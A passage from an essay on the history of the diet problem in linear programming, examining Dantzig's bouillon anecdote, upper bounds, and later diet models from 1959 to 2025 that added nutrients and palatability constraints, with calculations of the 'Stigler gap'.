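The bouillon data were probably fine, but the model lacked a constraint on salt. MyFoodData's *Nutrition Facts for Soup, beef broth, cubed, dry* lists 864 milligrams of sodium per cube, so 200 cubes contain about 173 grams, equivalent to nearly a pound of salt. That is 72 times the daily sodium limit of 2,400 milligrams that Gebhardt and Thomas give. Four cubes in a cup of water make a drink about as salty as the sea, so Dantzig was hardly exaggerating when he called it "pure brine".

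The doctor's answer explains why the limit was missing. Nutritional requirements at the time were advice for people who already ate more or less normal food. Such people need to know how much vitamin C to get, but taste already keeps them from eating a pound of salt. A list of minimums was good enough for them, but it was an incomplete set of constraints for a program that didn't account for taste.

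Dantzig's cap of three cubes was about right for bouillon, since three cubes contain 2,592 milligrams of sodium, slightly more than the modern limit. But the problem was salt, and he had capped only one salty food. If soy sauce had been on the list, its ratio of 0.55 would have put it ahead of bran. With calories as the only other constraint, the next menu would have been three bouillon cubes and about ten cups of soy sauce. A limit on sodium would have prevented large amounts of either.

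Table salt would have been worse still. It has weight, almost no water and no calories, so without a limit on sodium the problem would have been unbounded. Dantzig got definite answers, so his list of foods cannot have included salt without a cap. Diet models now usually prevent such results. The NEOS Guide describes the typical requirement for each nutrient as a minimum and a maximum, and treats limits on servings as optional additions that improve the menu.

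Choosing dry weight as the objective was a deeper problem, because neither better data nor a salt limit would have solved it. A large cucumber weighs 301 grams but has only 12 grams of dry matter, while a tablespoon of molasses has 14, so the molasses counts as more filling by Dantzig's measure. Subtracting the water prevents a diet of water, but it also removes most of the bulk of vegetables, fruit and soup.

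Bran is a less clear-cut case. It is bulky and full of fibre, so a high score seems reasonable, and Anne was willing to serve some. The mistake was to treat the second pound as no less desirable than the first spoonful. Capping a food fixed this for that food, but dry weight was still a poor measure of fullness. After each cap, most of the calories went to another food that scored well by the same measure, and with hundreds of foods on the list this could have gone on for a long time.

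### How much of the story to believe

Some of the amounts in the story fit the calorie limit much better than others. The 200 bouillon cubes fit well, since at about 6 calories each they total roughly 1,200 calories and leave about 300 for everything else. They would also supply 124 grams of protein and 16 milligrams of iron, more than Stigler's allowances of 70 grams and 12 milligrams. The other foods would mainly have had to provide vitamins and some calcium, which seems possible.

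Two pounds of bran, however, have about 1,960 calories, and two pounds of molasses about 2,130. Either alone is well over 1,500. Dantzig may have used a table with lower calorie figures or remembered a little over a pound as two pounds.

The 500 gallons of vinegar are much harder to explain. They would fit within the calorie limit only if vinegar had at most 3 calories a gallon. Real vinegar has between 500 and 800, depending on which of the figures above is used. At the higher figure, 500 gallons have about 400,000 calories. The water error alone cannot account for this because it affects only the objective, so the calorie figure would have to be wrong too.

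If the data source had listed vinegar with no calories, vinegar would have added to the score without using up any of the allowance, and the problem would have been unbounded. An answer of exactly 500 gallons requires either a positive calorie figure of less than a tenth of a calorie per 100 grams or some other limit that Dantzig did not mention. The story may also be a joke that grew over the years.

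Matoušek and Gärtner tell a more modest version, in which the first optimum contained "several liters of vinegar" and removing the vinegar led to about 200 bouillon cubes. They do not mention bran or molasses, and they describe the story as one "whose truth is not entirely out of the question". Several litres is about what the model should have produced. If vinegar has a normal calorie figure and a water content of zero, 1,500 calories allow roughly 7 litres of it, and somewhat less once other foods are included. This does not prove that the textbook version is the original, because they may have toned down an amount they found unbelievable.

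The general course of events is believable because a known kind of error explains the first menu, the ratios put the foods in the right order, and the bouillon figure fits the calorie limit. But Dantzig was writing more than thirty years after the runs, and the printouts are not available to check, so the exact amounts, especially the 500 gallons, do not deserve much trust.

### Did upper bounds begin with bouillon cubes?

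Dantzig ended the bouillon part of the story by claiming that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began with his limit of three cubes.

This is hard to accept literally, because an upper bound such as x ≤ 3 is just another linear constraint, and linear programs allowed those from the start. Dantzig had also worked with bounded variables before he invented the simplex method. In a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, he recalls that part of his doctoral thesis dealt with what would now count as a linear program, with infinitely many variables or constraints, "whose variables were bounded between zero and one".

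The claim makes more sense if it refers to special methods for handling upper bounds efficiently, which appeared in the mid-1950s. Abraham Charnes and Carlton Lemke wrote a report on "the bounded variables problem" at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1954. Dantzig's *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming* followed in the April 1955 issue of *Econometrica*. If the diet runs took place in 1953, when a 701 also solved Stigler's problem, they came before both. But Dantzig gives no date for them, so they may have come later.

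It is also doubtful that a diet created the need for such methods. The usual way to handle a cap is to add an equation, and adding a handful was no great burden. For the bouillon cubes, the equation would be x + x* = 3, where x* is the unused part of the allowance.

Dantzig and Johnson (1957), in *Upper Bounded Variables in Linear Programming*, explain how capacity limits could make a transport problem too large to be practical for the standard simplex method. Shipping goods from 10 factories to 20 cities takes 30 equations, one for each factory and each city. A capacity limit on each of the 200 possible routes adds 200 more. The total of 230 is more than the two hundred or so that Dantzig and Johnson considered practical at the time. Their examples of upper bounds are limits on factory output and on traffic, and they do not mention diets.

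Their solution leaves out the extra equations. In the ordinary simplex method, the foods outside the current working set are all at zero. Dantzig and Johnson let them be at either zero or their caps. If adding bouillon improves the score, for example, the method adds it until some other food reaches a limit or the bouillon reaches its cap of three cubes. If the bouillon reaches its cap first, it stays at three, and the method moves on to the next food that would improve the score. The diet is optimal when the score can't be improved by adding a food that is at zero or reducing one that is at its cap.

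By 1957 upper bounds were in common use, and Dantzig and Johnson expected to see more of them as models became more realistic. They wrote that upper bounds typically bring more activities into the solution, because the favoured ones "are not allowed to carry the whole load". This fairly describes what happened to Dantzig's menus. His claim probably means that the bouillon cubes taught him personally the value of upper bounds, which may well be true. The available evidence does not show that they prompted the first use of upper bounds in the field.

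The 1957 paper also contains a technique that would have limited the bran better than a simple cap. Dantzig and Johnson used it for costs that rise with the amount of an activity, but it works just as well for benefits that fall. One divides a food into portions, each with its own upper bound and a lower score than the portion before it. Suppose the first 100 grams of any food count in full and the second 100 grams count half. The second portion of bran then scores 0.21 grams per calorie, less than the 0.30 of the first portion of molasses. The solution therefore includes another food before the amount of bran becomes absurd, and the problem is still a linear program.

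The score must fall with each additional helping, and someone has to decide how quickly. If the second helping of bran scored higher than the first, the best diet could include the second helping without the first.

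## Solving the problem again with other goals and more nutrients, 1961 to 2001

Stigler's list of nutrients was short and Dantzig's objective was poor, so a longer list or a better objective might have produced ordinary meals. Later researchers tried both. In 1961 Smith minimized calories instead of cost. In 1976 Bassi minimized cost again but raised the number of nutrients from nine to 16. *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) updated the problem with the prices and nutritional advice of the late 1990s.

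### Haddock and forty lettuce leaves

The problem that gave Smith broth and pecans was preparation for a larger one, with minimums for eight nutrients: vitamins A, B1, B2, C and E, calcium, iron and protein. Smith started with almost 400 foods and cut them to about 30. Many were dropped because another food had more of the nutrients and fewer calories, which is Stigler's test with calories in place of dollars. Smith also dropped foods that were out of season for part of the year or hard to find in a neighbourhood supermarket, such as Japanese persimmons. Smith left out others, such as watercress and barley, as unpalatable, and invited readers who liked them to formulate their own models.

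The optimal daily diet Smith found had 349 calories and consisted of 40.3 lettuce leaves, 14.08 ounces of haddock, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops, and just under half a cup of wheat germ.

The total of 349 calories is about an eighth of the 2,700 that Bassi later took as a man's daily allowance, so nobody could live on it for long. Smith made calories the objective and set no minimum for them, which removed the only constraint that would have prevented starvation. The total was as high as 349 mostly because of the protein requirement. The required 70 grams, at about 4 calories per gram, provide about 280 calories, or four-fifths of the total.

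Removing unpalatable foods did not help much, because Smith judged each food by itself. Lettuce is palatable, but few people want to eat 40 leaves of it every day.

Smith's printed figures also have problems. The remaining 69 calories seem too few for all the carbohydrate and fat in the greens and the wheat germ. The diet also meets the B1 and calcium requirements exactly and the protein requirement almost exactly, but exceeds every other requirement by at least 30 percent. A corner with four foods needs four binding constraints, and this diet has only three. It must therefore be possible to change the amounts of the four foods without changing the B1, calcium or protein and without raising the calories. Unless one of the printed totals is wrong, there was another diet at least as good as Smith's.

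### A fifth food for a tenth of a calorie

Smith also reported a second-best diet with 349.28 calories, only 0.22 more than the best. It had 0.43 cups of cabbage instead of the wheat germ and 66.2 lettuce leaves instead of 40.3, and it still included haddock and turnip tops.

Any mixture of these two diets also meets the requirements. Half of each would have five foods, about 53 lettuce leaves and 349.17 calories. Mathematicians call a set convex if it contains every such mixture of its members, which explains the pun in the paper's subtitle, *A Linear Programming Model for Convex Economists*. Including the fifth food adds about a tenth of a calorie, which no dieter would notice. Smith warned that the vitamin and mineral content of many foods depends on the soil, which could easily matter more. But if the only goal is to minimize calories, that tenth of a calorie still rules out the more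 varied diet.

The paper is partly a joke. Smith estimated that the diet would cost about $25 a month if grocers gave away their turnip tops. Otherwise, the dieter would have to ask the checkout clerk to twist off the tops and throw the turnips away. Smith also suggested that "impecunious economists and graduate students" might want to add a limit on spending.

The idea behind it was sensible, though. Drugstores and supermarkets were selling powdered and liquid diets of 900 calories a day. Smith's four foods used 349 of those calories and left about 550, enough for almost three-quarters of a pound of lean beef. On this reading, the four foods were meant to be only part of a day's eating. They supplied the nutrients in as few calories as possible, so the dieter could choose the rest of the day's food for pleasure.

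Smith also mentioned adding variety by requiring small amounts of other foods within the linear program. If the diet must contain at least lⱼ of food j, one writes xⱼ = lⱼ + yⱼ, treats the extra amount yⱼ as the variable, and subtracts the nutrients in lⱼ from the requirements. The problem then has no more variables or constraints than before. This raises the calories of the optimal diet, which Smith considered a disadvantage, but adding the same foods afterwards raises them at least as much, because the diet still includes haddock and lettuce to supply nutrients that the added foods already contain.

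### Sixteen nutrients

Bassi used the July 1975 prices of 117 foods in the supermarkets of Bloomington and Normal, Illinois. The new requirements were phosphorus, magnesium, zinc, folacin (a B vitamin now usually called folate), and vitamins B6, B12 and E. The official list had 19 allowances, but Bassi had to leave out three because the amounts in some foods, even common ones, were unknown.

The optimal diet was two-thirds flour by weight. Its daily ration was 11.6 ounces of white flour, 9.8 of whole wheat flour, 4.7 of red beans, 2.3 of cabbage, 2.1 of spinach, 1.1 of dried skimmed milk and 0.4 of beef kidney. It cost 44 cents a day, or $159.58 a year.

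This is very nearly Stigler's 1939 diet, with a different bean and with kidney where the exact solution has liver. Bassi found it remarkable that the efficient foods had changed so little in thirty years, even though prices, requirements and the foods on sale had all changed. To separate the effects, Bassi also solved the problem with only Stigler's nine nutrients, using both the old and the new allowances.

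| Requirements, all at 1975 prices | Foods in the diet | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine nutrients, 1945 allowances | 6 | $163.63 |
| Nine nutrients, 1975 allowances | 6 | $139.14 |
| 16 nutrients, 1975 allowances | 7 | $159.58 |

Requiring seven more nutrients added one food to the diet and $20.44 to its yearly cost. Experts had meanwhile lowered six of the nine old allowances, including calories from 3,000 to 2,700 and vitamin B2 from 2.7 milligrams to 1.6. Those revisions saved $24.49, more than the seven new nutrients added.

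The added requirements had so little effect because most of them did not bind. Bassi's diet meets seven requirements exactly. Five of them, calories, calcium and vitamins A, B2 and C, also bind in the exact solution to Stigler's problem. The other two, zinc and folacin, are new. The diet exceeds the remaining five new requirements, supplying from 106 percent of the allowance for B6 to 308 percent for B12, so Bassi could have deleted all five without changing the optimal diet. Plant foods have practically no B12, so the kidney and the dried milk must supply it, and even less than half an ounce of kidney provides a lot.

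The exercise was still worthwhile. The cost rose, so the nine-nutrient diet must have fallen short of at least one of the seven new allowances. If it had met them all, it would have remained the cheapest. The longer list corrected the shortfall. Adding a minimum can correct a shortage of a nutrient that the earlier list left out, but only if experts have set a requirement for that nutrient and someone has measured it in food. Smith ran into this difficulty, since nobody had established minimums for some nutrients.

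Bassi also found that, with the same nine nutrients and the old allowances, the cheapest diet cost 173 percent more than Stigler's had in August 1944, while the official food price index had risen about 238 percent. Bassi suggested that Americans were buying more fast food, which made the efficient foods relatively cheaper. Part of the gap would exist anyway, because a new optimum can avoid foods that have become expensive, and Bassi chose from 117 foods while Stigler had 80 in 1944.

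Bassi acknowledged that the calculation ignored taste, appearance, and nutrients lost in storage and cooking, and advised against applying the answer blindly. Bassi still thought consumers could use it to plan their meals.

### Seven tablespoons of lard

Garille and Gass kept Stigler's 77 foods. Official price statistics covered only 30 of them, so they took prices from a supermarket chain in the Baltimore and Washington area in April 1998. According to INFORMS, the optimal diets for people aged 25 to 50 were as follows.

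| Food | Man, per day | Woman, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 1.31 cups | 1.13 cups |
| Rolled oats | 1.32 cups | 1.61 cups |
| Milk | 16 fl oz | 16.7 fl oz |
| Peanut butter | 3.86 tbsp | 3.31 tbsp |
| Lard | 7.28 tbsp | 2.59 tbsp |
| Beef liver | 0.0108 oz | 0.00724 oz |
| Bananas | 1.77 | 1.2 |
| Oranges | 0.0824 | 0.234 |
| Shredded cabbage | 0.707 cup | 0.561 cup |
| Carrots | 0.314 | 0.219 |
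| Potatoes | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Pork and beans | 0.53 cup | 0.297 cup |
| Cost per year | $651.27 | $535.27 |

The choice of foods is much better. There are twelve instead of five, all familiar, and they cover the six food groups that the US Department of Agriculture used at the time. Porridge with milk and a banana is a normal breakfast. The amounts are less reasonable, especially the nearly half a cup of lard.

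The diets include lard for its calories. A tablespoon weighs about 13 grams, so the man's lard supplies roughly 850 calories a day. The woman's supplies about 550 fewer, which is the largest difference between the two diets. Once the other foods have supplied the vitamins and minerals, only calories are missing, and the optimal diet gets them from the cheapest source, whereas a cook would spread them over the whole menu.

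The amount of liver, by contrast, is too small to be a sensible serving. A hundredth of an ounce a day is about a third of a gram, or a quarter of a pound in a year. Amounts in a linear program can take any value, with no minimum serving, so the optimum will include a sliver of liver if that is the cheapest way to supply the last bit of some nutrient.

Rounding such amounts does not always work, as the packaged dinners of Fourer and colleagues show. Their more varied menu required 5.36 packages of beef, 9.31 of spaghetti and 10 of ham. Rounding both fractions up exceeds the sodium limit, rounding both down leaves too little vitamin B2, and rounding one each way also fails. The cheapest menu in whole packages has 9 of beef, 7 of spaghetti and 8 of ham. It costs only $1.24 more than the fractional menu, but rounding would not produce it. Finding it requires an integer program, a linear program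 whose variables must be whole numbers, which is generally much harder to solve than an ordinary linear program.

Garille and Gass's diets also fail some of the nutritional standards. They exceed the maximum for manganese and contain too little copper and polyunsaturated fat, and the man's diet also has too little carbohydrate. Garille and Gass must therefore have left these limits out of the calculation or relaxed them. A diet that met all the limits would have been different and probably more expensive, if one could be made from the 77 foods.

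### Why the excesses remain

Smith's diet contains 23,513 units of vitamin A, although only 5,000 are required, and 210 milligrams of vitamin C, seven times the minimum. Adding more minimums does not prevent such excesses.

Foods contain nutrients in fixed proportions. Anyone who eats turnip tops for the calcium gets the vitamin A too. A diet with 23,513 units of vitamin A meets the minimum just as well as one with 5,000, and the objective does not include the surplus. Adding a minimum for another nutrient may change the foods and reduce the surplus, but it may just as well increase it.

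An excess of a nutrient does not always make a diet bad, but a problem with only minimums does not distinguish harmful excesses from harmless ones, as Dantzig learned when his solution included too much bouillon.

Fourer and colleagues tried the bluntest remedy. Their 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese supply more than twice the required vitamin C. When they required exactly the minimum of all four vitamins, the optimum became about 19.5 packages of chicken, 16.3 of macaroni and 4.3 of meat loaf. The cost rose from $88.20 to $89.99. That is three foods instead of one for less than two dollars, but there is no medical reason to forbid a little extra vitamin C. It makes more sense to set a maximum where too much of something is harmful:

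bᵢ ≤ aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ uᵢ

where bᵢ is the minimum for nutrient i, as before, and uᵢ is the largest safe amount.

Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, give data for corn flour, black beans and butternut squash that show how a maximum can add a food to the cheapest diet. A 30-year-old woman needs at least 18 milligrams of iron and 700 micrograms of vitamin A a day. Squash is the only source of vitamin A, and corn flour is the cheapest source of iron. With only these two minimums, the cheapest diet is about 5.9 servings of corn flour and 0.94 of squash, for $2.42. It has about 2,650 calories, and she needs 2,330. If the diet must also match her energy needs, the cheapest diet is 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.48. The limit on calories adds beans because they have three times as much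 iron per calorie as corn flour. Many peoples of the Americas have long lived on corn, beans and squash.

The full version of this classroom exercise has 60 foods from a Boston supermarket, 21 nutrient minimums, 16 maximums and a fixed number of calories. The optimal diet has 11 foods for a woman and 8 for a man, and in each case the number of foods equals the number of binding constraints. Wallingford and Masters describe these as familiar foods that students can imagine eating. They attribute the extreme amounts in early diets to setting only minimums, and the greater variety in recent diets to setting both minimums and maximums on more nutrients.

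That is partly convincing. Their maximum for total fat, for example, limits lard and every other fat at once. But the answer still depends on tiny differences in cost. When the price of fat-free milk rises from 30 to 60 cents a serving, whole milk replaces it in the woman's diet, and the total cost rises only from $2.88 to $2.89 a day.

Nutrient limits of either kind also leave out much of what nutritionists now recommend. Wallingford and Masters point out that the diets would not meet official guidelines, which recommend certain amounts of vegetables, fruit and other food groups. Using World Bank data for 2021, they put the average worldwide cost of adequate nutrients at $2.45 a day, compared with $3.56 for a diet with the recommended food groups.

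## Adding constraints for taste and variety, 1959 to 1980

Nutrient limits affect taste only by accident, so several researchers added palatability constraints, which were meant to make the diet resemble what people eat. Like every constraint in a linear program, a palatability constraint must apply to a weighted sum, but many rules fit that form. A constraint can cap beans, set a minimum for eggs, fix the amount of coffee, or require that two foods go together. For example, if x₁ is the number of servings of breakfast cereal and x₂ the number of servings of milk, then "at least one serving of milk with each serving of cereal" becomes x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.

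These constraints also made it possible to calculate how much taste adds to the cost of a diet. Stigler had left taste out to isolate the cost of nutrition, and he could only infer from the dieticians' menus what they spent the rest of the money on. The difference in cost between the cheapest adequate diet and the cheapest one that also meets taste requirements is now called the Stigler gap.

### From six foods to 62

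The name comes from Victor Smith of Michigan State University, not the Paul Smith associated with the haddock and lettuce. Victor Smith published a paper on linear programs for palatable diets in 1959, followed by the book *Electronic Computation of Human Diets* (Smith, 1964). In the book, he planned food for two 45-year-old adults and their 18-year-old daughter, using May 1955 prices in Lansing, Michigan. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) describes the book's series of models.

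The first, which Victor Smith called the "midget model", had minimums for 11 nutrients and a minimum and maximum for calories. Its optimum cost 33.6 cents per person per day and had six foods: milk, margarine, carrots, potatoes, ham butts and enriched flour. This is remarkably normal for a diet chosen on nutrition alone, and a cook could make several dinners from it.

The cook would have trouble baking, though, so the next version added five cooking aids: baking powder, baking soda, flavouring extracts, mustard and vinegar. Dantzig had struck vinegar off his list because it was not a food, but this version included it in the small quantities people normally use.

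A "small model" then paired foods that people serve together, such as bread and butter. It also required specific amounts of some foods, capped others and raised the number of cooking aids to ten. The "large model" relied on a survey of what families bought. Victor Smith set a minimum quantity for each of the 41 foods that at least 90 percent of the surveyed families had consumed. The optimal diet had 62 foods and cost 52.3 cents per person per day, 56 percent more than the midget model's.

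At least 41 of those 62 foods were certain to be in the diet before anyone ran the program. A minimum taken from a survey has an advantage over one the modeller makes up, because it records what people bought. But it also turns common habits into requirements. If nearly every family buys coffee, the cheapest "palatable" diet includes coffee, even for a family that would happily give it up to save money.

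### Thirty-five requirements for two couples

In *The Economy Diet* (1974), Jerry Foytik, an agricultural economist at the University of California, Davis, relied on judgment instead of a survey to plan a month's food for two couples. Professor Elder was retiring on a modest pension. His successor, Mr. Younger, was finishing a dissertation, and Mrs. Younger was pregnant. Both couples wanted to spend as little as possible, with a separate allowance for entertaining because guests might expect more lavish food.

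Each diet had to supply nine nutrients and meet 35 palatability requirements. Most were caps on cheap foods, such as 6 pounds of dry beans, 6 pounds of rice, 12 pounds of bananas and 4 pounds of cabbage a month. Minimums for meat, milk, eggs, fruit and vegetables required the diets to include more expensive foods. A few items had fixed amounts, including a jar of instant coffee, a bottle of ketchup and 75 cents' worth of spices, mustard and the like.

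Flour is a very cheap source of nutrients, but a program that treats flour, yeast and shortening as separate foods can include them in proportions that no baker could use. Foytik therefore combined ingredients into five dough mixes and four pasta casseroles with fixed recipes, a small step towards planning by dishes. Each combination is a single variable, so the problem remains linear.

The Elders' food cost $28.60 a month and the Youngers' $34.20. The Elders' list included 30 pounds of flour, 12 pounds of bananas and 5.2 pounds of dried milk, and chicken was their only meat. The flour was exactly enough for ten packages of dough mix, the cap on breadstuffs. The bananas were at their cap too. Foytik noted that meat, milk and eggs were all at their minimums. When a cheap food stops at its cap or an expensive one at its minimum, the modeller has set the amount.

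Without the palatability requirements, the cost fell by almost half, to $15.20 for the Elders and $18.30 for the Youngers. Even with these requirements, the diets cost only about 35 percent as much as the US Department of Agriculture's "low-cost" food plan, which came to $77.40 and $102.80 a month for couples of the same ages. Foytik attributed only a small part of this difference to prices. The government's dieticians had included three times as much meat, 75 percent more eggs and 40 percent more milk and cheese, but 40 percent less flour and baked goods.

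Foytik called the requirements "my arbitrary cultural standard" and expected another researcher to choose different ones, perhaps by defining palatability as agreement with what people normally buy. This is a serious concession, because the cost of the diet depends directly on the choice. But the government's plan also contained a cultural standard, and nobody had written it down, so readers had no figures to change. Foytik wanted anyone who publishes the cost of a diet to state what standard of taste, variety and prestige it assumes and roughly how much that standard adds to the cost. Foytik's own 35 requirements are printed, so a reader who thinks 12 pounds of bananas is too many can change the figure and solve the problem again.

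### Three spoonfuls of sugar, twice

Mitchell Locks, a professor of management science at Oklahoma State University, made the most detailed attempt of the period to measure the Stigler gap. He used January 1976 prices for 392 foods from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma. The diet was for a moderately active man between 23 and 50 and covered 30 days, or 90 meals. It had to meet a minimum for each of 11 nutrients and stay within a maximum for all of them except niacin.

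Locks counted food in standard servings, required whole numbers of them, and solved two versions of the problem. In the first version, the only limit on an individual food was 90 servings a month, or one at every meal. The cheapest diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55 a month, or 52 cents a day.

At every meal, the man would have had about a tablespoon of brown sugar, a smaller spoonful of white sugar, an ounce of margarine and a few almonds. He would also have had hominy grits, a small chocolate cookie and a vanilla wafer at nearly every meal, and pinto beans at about two meals a day. The margarine would have supplied about 600 of the day's 2,500 calories.

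Sugar and margarine are in the diet because they are cheap calories, like the lard in Garille and Gass's diet. There are 90 servings of each sugar because the program capped each at one serving per meal for the month. That cap has no basis in nutrition, and without it the diet would probably have contained even more of the cheaper sugar. Because the program treated white and brown sugar as different foods, brown sugar was still available when white sugar reached its limit, just as molasses was still available in Dantzig's program after bran was limited.

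The count of 20 foods makes the diet sound more varied than it is, because six of them appear only once in the month, including a single coconut cookie and one serving of onions. The whole-number requirement probably explains these single servings. If fractions were allowed, a corner of this problem could have at most 11 foods strictly between zero and their caps, one for each nutrient, but Locks's diet has 16. One cookie or one serving of onions can make a small adjustment when full servings of the main foods fall just short of a nutrient limit or slightly exceed it.

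Locks also priced Stigler's diets in the local shops in July 1976. The 1939 diet would have cost 71 cents a day and the 1944 diet 63 cents, both more than the new optimum. With 392 foods to choose from, the program could find better bargains at Oklahoma prices than beans, flour and cabbage.

### Caps that fix the diet

For the second version, Locks borrowed an idea from dieticians, the separation rating. This is the minimum number of meals between two servings of the same food. A food with a rating of s can appear at most once in every s + 1 meals, so its monthly cap is

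u = 90 / (s + 1).

Locks had a rating for each of the 392 foods. A food rated 8 could appear no more than ten times in a month.

Twelve more constraints dealt with groups of foods. The diet had to include at least 60 servings of milk, 60 of meat, poultry or fish, 90 of vegetables, 120 of bread and cereal products, and 30 of fresh fruit or fruit juice. It could include at most 30 servings of breakfast cereal, 90 of butter or margarine, 10 of non-fruit desserts, 4 of fish, and 4 candy bars. Every serving of cereal required a serving of milk, and every serving of fish required one of tartar sauce.

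The new diet had 68 foods and cost $34.51 a month, or $1.15 a day.

| Servings per month | First diet | Second diet |
|---|---|---|
| Brown sugar | 90 | 1 |
| White sugar | 90 | 20 |
| Almonds | 90 | 2 |
| Hominy grits | 89 | 7 |
| Pinto beans | 65 | 4 |
| Margarine | 90 | 90 |
| Meat and poultry | 5 | 60 |
| Milk | 0 | 60 |
| Number of foods | 20 | 68 |
| Cost per day | $0.52 | $1.15 |

People would recognize this food, which includes hamburgers, chicken, muffins, potatoes, apple pie and four kinds of salad dressing, including mayonnaise. Two nutritionists who advised on the project thought it relatively good, but they had also helped set the nutrient limits, so their approval is not an independent test.

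Of the 68 foods, 56 are exactly at their caps. Locks rightly took this as evidence that the constraints were "very effective in causing variety". But the separation ratings had set those caps in advance, so the program determined which foods to include and the amounts of the other 12, but had little influence on the amounts of the 56.

The small number of constraints helps explain why so many foods are at their caps. The problem has 23 constraints, 11 for nutrients and 12 for groups. If fractional servings were allowed, a corner could have at most 23 foods strictly between zero and their caps, so any corner with 68 foods must have at least 45 at their caps. The whole-number diet need not be a corner, but it costs only a cent a month more than the best fractional one.

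The ratings therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the prices. If a dietician had given hamburgers a longer separation, the plan would have included fewer hamburgers and more of something else, regardless of what the eater wanted. Converting the ratings to monthly caps also loses the spacing between servings. A rating of 8 is meant to keep servings three days apart, but a cap of ten servings a month allows them at ten meals in a row, so someone still has to turn the shopping list into a menu.

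### Ketchup, juice and margarine

The group constraints worked, but the diet met them in the cheapest way their wording allowed. It has exactly 60 servings of milk and 60 of meat or poultry. Either fresh fruit or juice could meet the fruit requirement, and the diet used 22 servings of juice or juice drink and eight of banana. Locks remarked that the diet had no fresh fruit, apparently overlooking the bananas, which the printed table lists as a snack.

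The diet also seems to have met its minimum of 90 vegetable servings by counting ketchup, which the table lists as a vegetable. The other vegetables come to 80 servings, including dried beans and pickles but not potato chips, and ketchup adds exactly the ten still needed.

The limit on margarine did not reduce the amount in the diet. Locks allowed 90 servings of butter or margarine a month, the same as the general cap in the first version, and both diets contain 90. That is an ounce of margarine at every meal, which is a lot for a diet meant to be palatable, but neither the nutrient limits nor the taste limits excluded it. The tartar sauce never mattered, because fish had only a maximum and the optimal diet contained none.

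The second diet is not absurd, since ten servings of ketchup in a month are ordinary. But the program meets palatability constraints the same way it meets nutrient constraints, at the lowest total cost. When a requirement covers a group of foods, the program uses whichever members keep that cost lowest, so a careless definition of the group can matter as much as the number of servings.

The nutrient maximums mattered too. Victor Smith had expected calories, vitamin A and vitamin C to be at their lowest permitted levels in minimum-cost diets. Calories were at their minimum in both of Locks's diets, but vitamin C was at its minimum only in the first. Vitamin A was well above its minimum in the first diet. In the second, it was practically at its maximum, a constraint that Victor Smith's models did not have.

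### An unfinished search

Locks could not prove that either diet was the cheapest in whole servings. The usual method, branch and bound, starts by solving the problem with fractions allowed. If the answer contains 5.4 servings of cabbage, the method splits the problem in two, one with at most 5 servings and one with at least 6, and solves both. It keeps splitting until the answers are whole numbers. It can drop a branch once the cheapest fractional diet there costs at least as much as the cheapest whole-number diet found so far.

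Locks could abandon few branches early because there were 392 foods, many of them nearly interchangeable. He stopped after several experiments totaling about 75,000 steps and eight hours on an IBM 360/65.

The unfinished search hardly affects the result. Requiring whole servings can only raise the cost, so no whole-serving diet could cost less than the best fractional diet, which was $15.45 a month for the first problem and $34.50 for the second. The first whole-serving diet found can therefore be at most 10 cents a month above the cheapest possible, and the second at most one cent. Locks concluded that further searching was not worth the computer time and that ordinary linear programming was good enough.

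The same experience showed that a great many different diets cost almost the same. Locks found this encouraging, since a planner could choose among them to suit local tastes at very little extra cost. It also means that the presence of any one food in the optimal diet has little significance.

### How much does taste cost?

Locks put the Stigler gap for 1976 at 63 cents a day, the difference between $1.15 and 52 cents. The earlier models allow similar calculations.

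| Model | Nutrition only | With taste constraints | Gap as a share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor Smith, per person per day, 1955 | $0.336 | $0.523 | 36% |
| Foytik, the Elders, per month | $15.20 | $28.60 | 47% |
| Foytik, the Youngers, per month | $18.30 | $34.20 | 46% |
| Locks, one man per day, 1976 | $0.52 | $1.15 | 55% |

In these models, taste accounts for between about a third and a little over half of the cost. This supports Stigler's suspicion that taste and custom can explain a large part of the cost of dieticians' diets. The models don't establish how large a part, because each modeller decided what counted as acceptable. The Elders' gap, for example, rises from $13.40 a month to $62.20, or 80 percent of the full cost, when measured against the government's low-cost plan instead of Foytik's 35 requirements.

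The lower figure is uncertain too. Locks's "subsistence" diet already includes a limit of one serving per meal, which has more to do with variety than nutrition. This limit raises the baseline and narrows the gap. Bassi's cheapest diet cost 44 cents a day six months earlier, despite having more nutrient requirements and a shorter list of foods. Subtracting that from $1.15 would give a gap of 71 cents, although Bassi used prices from another state and set no nutrient maximums.

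Variety accounts for only part of the gap. The meat, poultry and milk in Locks's second diet cost almost $18 a month, more than the entire first diet. Some of that money replaced spending on beans and grits, but much of the 63 cents is the cost of eating meat twice a day and drinking two glasses of milk. Someone who was happy with beans could have had a varied diet for less.

Another approach starts from what people actually spend instead of adding taste constraints. Florencio's thesis, *The Efficiency of Food Expenditure Among Certain Working-Class Families in Colombia* (1967), written under Victor Smith's guidance, used records from a 1960 nutrition survey in eight cities to find the cheapest diet that would give each family the same nutrients it had been eating. On average, that diet would have cost 59 percent of what the family spent, leaving 41 percent for other purposes. The cost of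 the cheapest diet ranged from 37 percent of spending in the least efficient family to 77 percent in the most efficient.

Meat accounted for about 30 percent of the cost of the actual diets and almost none of the cost of the cheapest ones. Milk's share was about 4 percent in the actual diets and 33 percent in the cheapest ones. These families may have liked meat, but they may also not have known how much nutrition they could get from milk for the same money. The 41 percent combines what they paid for pleasure with what they lost because they lacked information, and comparing costs cannot separate the two.

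For two of the families, the "cheapest" diet cost more than they had spent. They had eaten beef liver, which is extremely rich in vitamin A. Florencio's list included only common foods, which excluded liver, so the program had to match their vitamin A intake with more expensive foods. Adding constraints can never lower the cost of the cheapest diet, but this comparison also changed the list of foods.

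Leung and Miklius (1997), in *Demand for Nutrition vs. Demand for Tastes*, argued that the cost of a typical minimum-cost diet does not show how cheaply people could satisfy the demand for nutrition, because no recipes exist to turn its raw foods into palatable meals. Using survey data from Hawaii, they estimated that taste accounted for about 70 percent of food spending when measured against a minimum-cost diet of raw foods, and about 60 percent against one made from reasonably popular recipes.

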